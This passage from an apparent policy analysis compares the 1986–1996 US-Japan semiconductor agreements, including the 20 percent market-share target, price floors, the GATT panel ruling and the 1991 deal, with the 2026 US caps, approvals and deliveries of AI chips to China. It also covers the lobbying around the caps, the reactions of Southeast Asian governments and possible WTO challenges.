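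Neglect is a less convincing explanation for chips. In 1984 American chipmakers made about half of chip sales in Europe and in Asian markets other than Japan, so they knew how to sell abroad. They may still have put less effort into Japan because they expected to lose there. If so, the agreement gave them a reason to hire Japanese sales engineers and design chips for Japanese customers, and some of the later sales resulted from both MITI's pressure and the firms' own work.

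A weak economy can raise foreign firms' market share even if their sales don't grow. Suppose foreign firms supply $16 of every $100 of chips that Japan buys. If Japanese companies cut their purchases of domestic chips by $20 and keep buying the same foreign ones, the foreign share rises to 20 percent. Japan's economy slowed sharply in the early 1990s, which may have helped foreign firms reach the target in 1992. But the slowdown can't explain the whole rise, because the share made its first gains in the late 1980s, when the economy was booming. The share also fell in mid-1993, when the economy was still weak.

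Japan's demand for chips was also changing. In the mid-1980s, televisions, stereos and other consumer electronics accounted for 47 percent of that demand, compared with 8 percent in the United States. American firms were stronger in chips for computers, so they would gain as Japan made more computers.

Even if Japan had stopped making consumer electronics entirely, this effect would have raised the foreign share from 8.5 percent to 16 percent at most. That figure assumes that foreign firms sold nothing to consumer electronics makers in 1986, so all their sales were in the other 53 percent of the market (8.5 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 16). To reach 20 percent, foreign firms also had to sell more to the remaining buyers. Those buyers' growing demand for microprocessors could explain part of that increase, but Flamm found that American sales grew across all types of chip. This leaves MITI's pressure and the American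 firms' efforts as the main causes, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

### How the choice of base decided the result

The 20 percent figure was a share of all the chips Japan used, including those that companies such as Fujitsu made for their own products. If those chips are excluded, foreign firms already had nearly 20 percent of the market before the agreement, by the SIA's own numbers.

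Let F be foreign sales, O the chips that Japanese firms sold to other companies in Japan, and C the chips they made for themselves. The two shares are

F ÷ (F + O + C) and F ÷ (F + O).

If F is 11 out of every 100 chips by value, the figure the SIA reported for American firms in 1984, the second share is close to 20 percent when C is about 44. Measured that way, a 20 percent target would have required almost no change.

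Irwin's figures for individual companies make 44 percent look rather high. Sanyo used 75 percent of its chips itself, Matsushita 55 percent and Fujitsu 50 percent, but NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and Toshiba each used only about 20 percent. Exports may explain part of the gap. A company that makes 100 chips, uses 20 and exports 30 has used 20 of the 70 that stayed in Japan, or 29 percent.

There are good arguments both for counting in-house chips as part of the market and for leaving them out. A company that makes its own chips is not looking for a supplier, and nobody counted IBM's chip plants as an American trade barrier. But Fujitsu could have closed a production line and bought from Intel, so a foreign seller might see Fujitsu's in-house production as a barrier. Even without in-house chips, the market was not fully open, because Japanese producers specialized in different chips and traded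 them with one another under long-term arrangements that outsiders found hard to break into.

The same adjustment hardly changes American firms' share of their home market. Producers that made chips mainly for themselves accounted for 15.8 percent of the North American market in 1991. Taking that proportion out of the 1984 figures would lower American firms' share at home from 83 percent to about 80 percent, though the years don't match. With both markets adjusted, American firms would have held roughly 80 percent at home and 20 percent in Japan, instead of 83 and 11, which is still a wide gap. The SIA's complaint that its members sold unusually little in Japan therefore still holds, but the 20 percent target means little, because American firms would already have been close to it in 1984.

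Latham goes further and calls Japan's closed chip market "an illusion" produced by selective numbers. His own car figures show how easily critics can do the same. American carmakers put their share of Japan's vehicle market at 1.4 percent in 1995, and Latham replaces this with 10.22 percent. He excludes buses, trucks and small cars from the market, because American carmakers made none for Japan, and counts all foreign carmakers instead of only American ones. Cars that the three big American companies built in the United States had 5 percent of this smaller market. Most of the increase comes from excluding buyers whom American firms had chosen not to serve.

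He is more persuasive about car parts. An advisory committee of American auto executives calculated that US parts makers had an average market share of 20.41 percent across the industrialized countries, and argued that they should have the same share in Japan. The average included 77.53 percent in Canada and 25.69 percent in Mexico, where American carmakers had their own plants. The shares in Germany, France, Britain and Italy ranged from 1.8 to 3.57 percent. A target based on those four countries would have been about 2.5 percent.

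### What Washington has approved for China

The 50 percent formula sets a maximum, so exporters comply with it even if they sell nothing. This ceiling is easy to confuse with approvals, which permit specific sales, and deliveries, which are the chips that buyers receive. The public knows how much was approved only because Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal authority on November 19, 2026, to release licensing records that are normally confidential.

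The records cover 21 applications for more than 3.4 million chips, of which BIS had approved 879,868 by May 11, 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest buyers and notes that the tables mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped":

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
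| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

Kuaishou, a video company, also received approval for 75,000 chips, apparently AMD's. The repeated figure looks like a standard limit for each buyer and supplier. The January rule contains no such limit, so BIS seems to have added one. ByteDance and Tencent could each get 150,000 chips because they applied through different companies for Nvidia's and AMD's products.

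The approved total is close to CNAS's estimated ceiling of 890,000 chips, but the formula sets a separate limit for each product, so Nvidia's unused allowance cannot go to AMD. CNAS estimated the limits at 850,000 for Nvidia's H200 and about 40,000 for AMD's MI325X. BIS had approved at most 655,000 Nvidia chips, well below the H200 estimate, and at least 225,000 AMD chips, more than five times the MI325X estimate.

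Converting the AMD chips into H200s makes the excess larger. An MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, roughly a third more than an H200, so 40,000 H200s equal about 30,000 MI325Xs by that measure. For 225,000 MI325Xs to fit under the formula, AMD would have needed to ship 450,000 to US customers, but CNAS's estimate implies about 60,000.

This does not prove that BIS broke its own rule. CNAS may have badly underestimated AMD's American sales, which it had to infer from outside data. If BIS applies the formula only to exports, AMD could also hold more licenses than it can use. Some approvals may predate the formula, since the records begin in December 2025 and the rule took effect in mid-January.

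The two figures also cover different places and dates. According to Huamani and Rugaber, the approvals include re-exports, transfers, and sales to buyers outside China with Chinese parent companies, which the formula excludes. BIS also kept approving sales after May, so the total is now higher than the published one. AsiaOne reported in July that the latest companies to get permission included a unit of the telecommunications company ZTE and two other Chinese firms.

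### What has reached China

No chips had arrived by May. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler called shipments trivial, and according to Quaggin, he was counting Hong Kong as well as mainland China.

The first sizable reported deliveries came in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* relays a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland and directed them toward Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many. The Financial Times put the US allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, which matches neither the 75,000 nor the 150,000 in the BIS tables.

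By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kress did not explain why Nvidia had since stopped shipping these products.

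At $20,000 to $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 120,000 H200s. That roughly fits deliveries of 10,000 each to several companies, perhaps with some additional buyers. The $2.4 billion can't also cover most of the chips in Hong Kong, since 600,000 chips for that amount would cost only $4,000 each. Nvidia or its distributors may still own that stock, or customers may have paid for some of it in another quarter.

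The Hong Kong chips show why it matters where an official does the counting:

| Measure | Approximate number | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the H200, as CNAS estimates it | 850,000 | BIS, through the formula |
| Nvidia chips approved by May 11 | At most 655,000 | BIS, case by case |
| H200s held in Hong Kong in November | 600,000 | Beijing, through import approvals |
| H200s delivered to each of several companies | 10,000 | Beijing, through import approvals |

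US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If exporters sent the 600,000 chips there under license, they have already used about 70 percent of the estimated ceiling, although hardly any Chinese data center is running the chips. It is not certain that they did. In November Nvidia described its shipments under the program as "limited", which is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips. That figure comes from unnamed sources, but Nvidia has reasons to make the program sound small.

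### When the buyer's government also sets a limit

When several authorities limit the same trade, the smallest limit determines how much of it takes place. Suppose the formula allows 850,000 H200s, BIS approves 650,000 and Beijing lets in 50,000. Chinese companies receive 50,000, and doubling the American ceiling or cutting it to 400,000 would not change that. If Beijing instead allowed 700,000, deliveries could rise to 650,000, because BIS's approvals would then be the smallest limit.

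That change could happen quickly, because chips in Hong Kong need only Chinese permission and a short journey, whereas a new order would need factory time, American testing and a license. A count of a few tens of thousands of delivered chips may therefore reflect China's computing power today but greatly understate what it could have within months. For a government worried about security, the approved total is a safer measure than the delivered total.

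Low deliveries help preserve the American lead in computing power, but they do not help keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. An official who cites very small shipments as proof that the policy is safe also concedes that it has won few customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

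In the 1980s Washington needed the Japanese government to push purchases up. Japanese companies had little wish to buy from American rivals, and pressure from MITI helped overcome their reluctance. Chinese companies today want more computing power than they can get, but Beijing is holding their purchases down to make them less dependent on American suppliers. The United States could use tariffs to press Tokyo. It has not tried to make Beijing accept H200s, and it would be strange to punish a rival for refusing chips that many in Congress don't want it to have.

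Nvidia's decision to halt shipments now also limits chip exports to China. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that the company left Chinese data center sales out of its next quarterly forecast. Unless Nvidia resumes shipping, a change of policy in Beijing would release the chips already in Hong Kong but bring no new ones, however many licenses BIS has issued.

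## How other countries and chip buyers changed the rules

Two groups hurt by the 1986 agreement had almost no part in writing it. Foreign governments whose companies bought Japanese chips challenged Japan's monitoring of export prices, which Japan ended after losing the case in 1988. American computer makers took longer to organize, but in 1991 they got the US price floors removed.

### Europe's complaint to GATT

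The European Community objected to the agreement at GATT in October 1986, a month after it took effect. It argued that the agreement had raised chip prices in the United States, putting American chip users at a disadvantage, and that Japan was now raising prices elsewhere at other countries' expense. It also suspected that American chipmakers were getting privileged access to the Japanese market. Talks failed, and in April 1987 GATT's Council agreed to set up a panel to examine the complaint.

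Other importers backed the Europeans. Singapore told the GATT panel that DRAM prices had risen from $1.80 to at least $2.70, and that deliveries now took up to three months, up from four to six weeks. Small local assemblers suffered most because they had no long-term contracts and could not hold large stocks. Hong Kong reported price increases of 20 to 50 percent for 256K DRAMs, and Brazil 10 to 25 percent.

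The panel found the price data unclear and saw only "some evidence" that export prices had risen. This did not help Japan, because GATT practice presumed that breaking a rule harmed other members, so the Europeans only had to show that Japan was restricting exports.

### Why MITI's requests counted as export restrictions

GATT's Article XI bars governments from restricting exports through quotas, licenses or "other measures", although they may charge duties and taxes. Japan argued that its trade ministry, MITI, had only made requests. It said companies could sell at any price, and that any choice to export less was a private decision not covered by GATT.

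An earlier GATT ruling had treated a minimum import price as a restriction, even though goods above that price could enter freely. The panel applied the same principle to exports below cost. It also noted that "measures" covers more than laws or regulations, so a request could count even if no company had to obey it. Japan had recently made a similar argument in a dispute over farm imports, when it wanted its informal limits on farm output to count as government measures and said it was "irrelevant" whether they were mandatory.

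Many government requests restrict nothing, so the panel set two conditions for counting one as a restriction. Companies must have enough reason to comply, and the restriction must depend essentially on government action.

MITI's requests met the first condition because, by April 1987, Japanese chipmakers knew that Tokyo had promised Washington it would stop exports priced below cost. They also knew that a breach would hurt Japan and that MITI had the data to identify the company responsible.

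For the second condition, the panel relied on Japan's own statements. Japan had told Washington that it used guidance "to achieve production cut-backs", and it told the panel that the system "would collapse" if firms pursued their own profits and ignored MITI. This implied that self-interest alone would not have stopped firms from exporting cheaply. Japan was in a difficult position because it had to convince Washington that its controls worked while telling GATT that it had none.

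The panel treated the licensing delays as a separate breach. Under an earlier ruling, a license issued within five working days counted as automatic and therefore harmless. Japan's delays of up to three months restricted exports, even if it refused no licenses.

Japan also argued that its controls followed the spirit of Article VI, which condemns harmful dumping. The panel ruled that Article VI could not justify the controls, because it only lets importing countries charge duties on dumped goods and does not mention action by exporting countries.

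### Why the market-access complaint failed

The Europeans also claimed that Japan favored American chips, which would break GATT's rule that an advantage given to one member must go to all. The panel found no evidence of this. Both the agreement and MITI's guidance to buyers referred to foreign chips in general. According to Japanese figures, sales of other foreign chips were growing faster than sales of American chips. The United States was also keeping some of its sanctions because sales of American chips had not grown as expected.

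The Europeans replied that Japanese buyers would assume they were supposed to buy American. The panel called this conjecture.

The United States told the panel that there was no secret understanding on preferential access. This was narrowly true, because the 20 percent target in the secret side letter covered all foreign companies. The letter would have shown the panel how much pressure was behind the purchases, but it would not have proved discrimination. In practice, American firms gained most from the target, because European firms had less than 1 percent of Japan's market as late as 1992.

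### Europe's own price floor

GATT members adopted the panel's report in May 1988. Adoption required consensus at the time, so Japan could have blocked it. Instead, as Irwin recounts, Japan announced that it would stop monitoring sales in third countries. Japan probably gave up little by doing so, because MITI had never accepted a duty to prevent dumping there and, with DRAMs scarce, few firms had any reason to sell below cost.

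The European Community asked for a GATT panel in February 1987, but it did not object to price floors as such. That same month, European chipmakers complained that Japanese firms were dumping chips in Europe. Bartl reports that the Japanese share of the European DRAM market rose from 24.6 percent in 1983 to 70.5 percent in 1987. In 1989 the two sides agreed on minimum prices, set at average production cost plus 9.5 percent profit. The US formula had added 8 percent, so a DRAM that cost $5 to produce would have had a floor of $5.40 in the United States and about $5.48 in Europe.

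The two positions were legally consistent. GATT's antidumping rules let an importing country settle a case by accepting exporters' promises on price. Europe could therefore ask Japanese firms to charge higher prices in Europe, but the rules did not let Washington have Tokyo impose them there. This distinction did not help European computer makers, who complained that the dumping had stopped long before and that the price floor only increased Japanese chipmakers' profits.

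### Why American chip buyers organized late

American computer makers protested the first price floors in 1986, but for more than two years no organization represented only them. The American Electronics Association included chipmakers as well as chip users. The Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers' Association (CBEMA) included Japanese companies. IBM, the largest buyer, belonged to the chipmakers' association, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA).

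Irwin writes that many buyers thought the high dumping margins were a bargaining tool and never believed they would have to pay such prices. A vice president of the computer maker Tandem said the company first learned of the agreement when suppliers warned that DRAM prices would rise two- to eightfold.

In July 1988 Tandem urged the American Electronics Association to seek "significant modifications" to the agreement, but the association did almost nothing. That September the association and the SIA agreed to explore replacing the price floors with faster dumping cases, in return for the association's support on access to the Japanese market. By December those talks had broken down.

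By then memory prices had surged enough to make a separate campaign worth the effort. In early 1989 the chief executives of IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard founded the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP). They invited other computer makers to join for $50,000 each and told them the chip agreement was the group's "first project". Apple, Compaq and Sun were among those that joined.

The CSPP copied what had worked for the SIA. Chief executives did the lobbying themselves, and members agreed on a position before they went to Washington. The buyers had always been larger and more numerous than the chipmakers, but they had no common position until 1989.

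### The bargain behind the 1991 agreement

The two groups first clashed over sanctions. The SIA wanted the administration of George H. W. Bush to name Japan a priority target for trade action because the foreign share of its chip market was still far below 20 percent. The CSPP called this "unnecessary and unwise" and said the agreement should not continue. The trade representative, Carla Hills, disliked the 20 percent figure, which she called "managed trade", but later said she would enforce the agreement.

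Her office did not choose between the two industries. It told the SIA and the CSPP to settle their differences themselves, and in October 1990 they produced a joint proposal:

| | What the SIA wanted | What the CSPP wanted | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price floors | Keep them | Abolish them | Abolish them, with faster dumping cases instead |
| 20 percent figure | Keep it | Largely indifferent | Keep it, with a new deadline at the end of 1992 |

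The SIA was willing to give up the price floors because few of its members still made DRAMs and market prices were well above the floors anyway. The CSPP accepted a target for sales in Japan as long as any sanctions spared its members. It had good reason to worry about sanctions, because in 1987 the Customs Service had ruled that some complete circuit boards counted as computers, so American companies that imported them from Japan had to pay the 100 percent tariff.

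Japan at first saw no need for another agreement. It accepted the 20 percent figure in the published text in exchange for an end to the remaining US sanctions, and the two governments reached a five-year agreement on June 4, 1991.

Under the new dumping procedure, Japanese firms kept their own cost records and had to hand them over within 14 days of a complaint. Commerce no longer told each firm its minimum price every quarter. A firm could cut its price immediately if its costs fell, but it risked a fast investigation if it cut too much.

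### The end of the 20 percent target

When the foreign share fell back to about 18 percent in 1993, Trade Representative Mickey Kantor asked for "emergency" talks. A MITI official told the Wall Street Journal that the more Washington complained, the more convinced Japan became that "we will never again negotiate a semiconductor-type arrangement".

Japan largely kept to that. The agreement expired at the end of July 1996, when the foreign share of Japan's chip market was well above 20 percent. Within days the two governments replaced it with a looser arrangement with no market-share target. Industry associations took over most of the work through a new council, which European and Korean chipmakers later joined. By then American chipmakers needed a target less, and Japan no longer faced sanctions that it had to negotiate to remove.

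### Did officials protect the agreement?

The price floors ended after only five years, which seems to count against Irwin's view that even officials who had opposed the agreement had a stake in defending it. In a comment published with Irwin's chapter, the economist Andrew Dick concludes that the chip industry failed to win protection that could last politically.

The 20 percent target fits Irwin's argument better. It survived under three trade representatives, including Hills, who had publicly criticized it. Officials seem to have cared more about keeping an agreement with Japan than about any one part of it. They dropped the price floors once the SIA stopped asking for them, and defended the target because the SIA still wanted it and the CSPP did not object. Irwin writes that the two groups had an effective veto.

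The expiry date also helped the computer makers. The 1986 agreement was set to end in July 1991 unless renewed, so its opponents only had to make renewal difficult. The 50 percent rule for AI chips has no expiry date, so its opponents have to persuade BIS or Congress to change it.

### Who wants the AI chip cap changed

The current dispute in Washington is mostly about whether China should get advanced chips at all, not whether 50 percent is the right figure.

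Nvidia and AMD would gain most from a higher cap, but in 2026 they have mainly tried to prevent tighter limits. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defense bill. In the 1980s, chip buyers inside the SIA restrained its demands for protection, but now its largest exporter, Nvidia, has helped steer it against export limits. *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (CBS News) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who was a longtime SIA board member, helped direct the association's lobbying. The campaign to preserve the industry's sales to China cost nearly $10.5 million.

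Large American chip buyers benefit from export limits because more chips are left for them, whereas the price floors hurt the computer makers of 1989 by making chips more expensive. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, supported the GAIN AI Act, the proposal to serve American customers first. They gain less from limits on the H200 itself because they have moved on to newer chips, though those chips need the same factories and memory as the H200.

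Some AI developers want stricter limits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales* (2026) reports. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs many chips itself, so the restrictions it supports on security grounds would also serve its commercial interest. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market.

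| Group | Main demand in 2025 and 2026 | Likely effect on licensed sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | No tighter limits from Congress | Stay at the current ceiling or rise |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Priority for American customers | Fall when chips are scarce |
| Supporters of the AI Overwatch Act | A Blackwell ban and a say for Congress over other chips | Fall, possibly to zero |
| Anthropic | No sales of powerful chips | Fall to zero |

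Congress has moved toward tighter limits since the Megaspeed investigation became a scandal. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that there was a "developing consensus" for limiting exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Supporters have added their proposals to the defense bill, which Faisal notes Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. So opponents would have to remove the provisions or vote against funding the military.

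Irwin's argument suggests that officials who approved chip sales would defend the policy, and Treasury Secretary Bessent and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler have done so. But scandal can make defending a policy politically risky. By mid-November, senior White House officials were discussing whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick should leave, partly because lawmakers doubted that his department was overseeing Nvidia's exports properly.

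### The five countries added in November 2026

Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand reserved the right to address the GATT panel in 1987, and Brazil and Singapore used it. The five countries for which BIS has now added license requirements are these four and Indonesia. The 50 percent formula does not cover their imports, so their concern is the November rule.

The four Asian governments have mostly avoided open opposition. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore said it did not condone companies using their ties to the country to evade foreign laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centers. Indonesia was asking its companies how the rule would affect them. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary there at the FBI's request and found server racks without AI chips.

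Malaysia has the most at stake, with nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Its position hardened within three weeks:

- On November 18, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centers should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).
- By December 1, he had asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysian officials lacked the records to enforce the rule.
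- Also by December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).
- By December 6, he had told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the effects, because tens of thousands of jobs could be at risk. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) adds that he had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister.

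Anwar's distinction conflicts with the rule, which largely exempts American buyers, so the burden falls mainly on the investors he wants to protect.

These governments have some leverage because BIS needs their help to inspect data centers and trace chips. But it is less clear what they must do to get the restrictions lifted. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries* (2026) notes that the rule does not set out the evidence against each country. In 1987 Japan knew which complaints it had to resolve, and Washington removed tariffs as Japan resolved them.

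### Would GATT's security exception cover the cap?

Article XI remains in force under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which replaced the GATT system in 1995. The 50 percent cap is easier to challenge under Article XI than MITI's guidance was, because the cap operates through export licenses, which the article names. A complainant would not need to show that the cap meets the 1988 panel's two conditions.

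That panel's reasoning might be more useful against China. Article XI covers imports as well as exports, and Chinese officials have reportedly told companies to buy H200s only when necessary. Companies have strong reasons to obey, and the restriction depends on the government. China would therefore risk facing a similar claim if it challenged the American cap.

Washington's main defense would be Article XXI, which lets a government take "action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Two of the circumstances it lists matter for a chip cap: trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military, and "war or other emergency in international relations".

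Lawyers disagree first about who decides whether the exception applies. The United States has long maintained that each government judges this for itself. In 2019 a WTO panel on Russia's limits on transit from Ukraine rejected that view, holding that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether a measure is plausibly connected to it. In 2022 another panel found that US steel and aluminum tariffs did not qualify because the tensions behind them were not serious enough, a ruling the United States rejected.

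They could also disagree about whether chips sold under the cap supply a military. Exporters have to certify that the chips are not for military use, which makes it awkward for the United States to argue that they supply one. The United States could answer that the same chips can serve civilian and military users, and that buyers could still divert them after the exporter has signed the certificate.

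It is harder to say whether protecting domestic supply, as the cap does, serves national security. One argument is that computing power now matters so much to defense that keeping American buyers supplied is itself a security interest. The opposing argument is that the rule protects every American customer, including companies with no role in defense, and that by collecting a 25 percent tariff on the chips, the government treats them partly as ordinary trade.

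A complainant might be able to challenge only part of the rule. In the 1980s the European Community challenged the delays caused by Japan's price checks but not its security licensing. Another government could accept BIS's screening of Chinese buyers but challenge the requirement to serve American customers first. Washington would reply that the conditions form a single security policy.

GATT has a separate exception for critical shortages, but it covers only temporary export limits on essential goods. The WTO's appeals body interpreted it narrowly in 2012, when the United States, the European Union and Mexico won a case against Chinese limits on raw material exports. The 50 percent formula would fit this exception poorly, since the formula has no end date and applies even when American buyers no longer want the chip.

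A ruling against the United States might change nothing. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can leave a dispute unresolved by appealing. When China filed a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, Washington replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. Japan accepted the 1988 ruling even though it could have blocked it, but Washington has shown no sign that it would accept a ruling against its chip controls.
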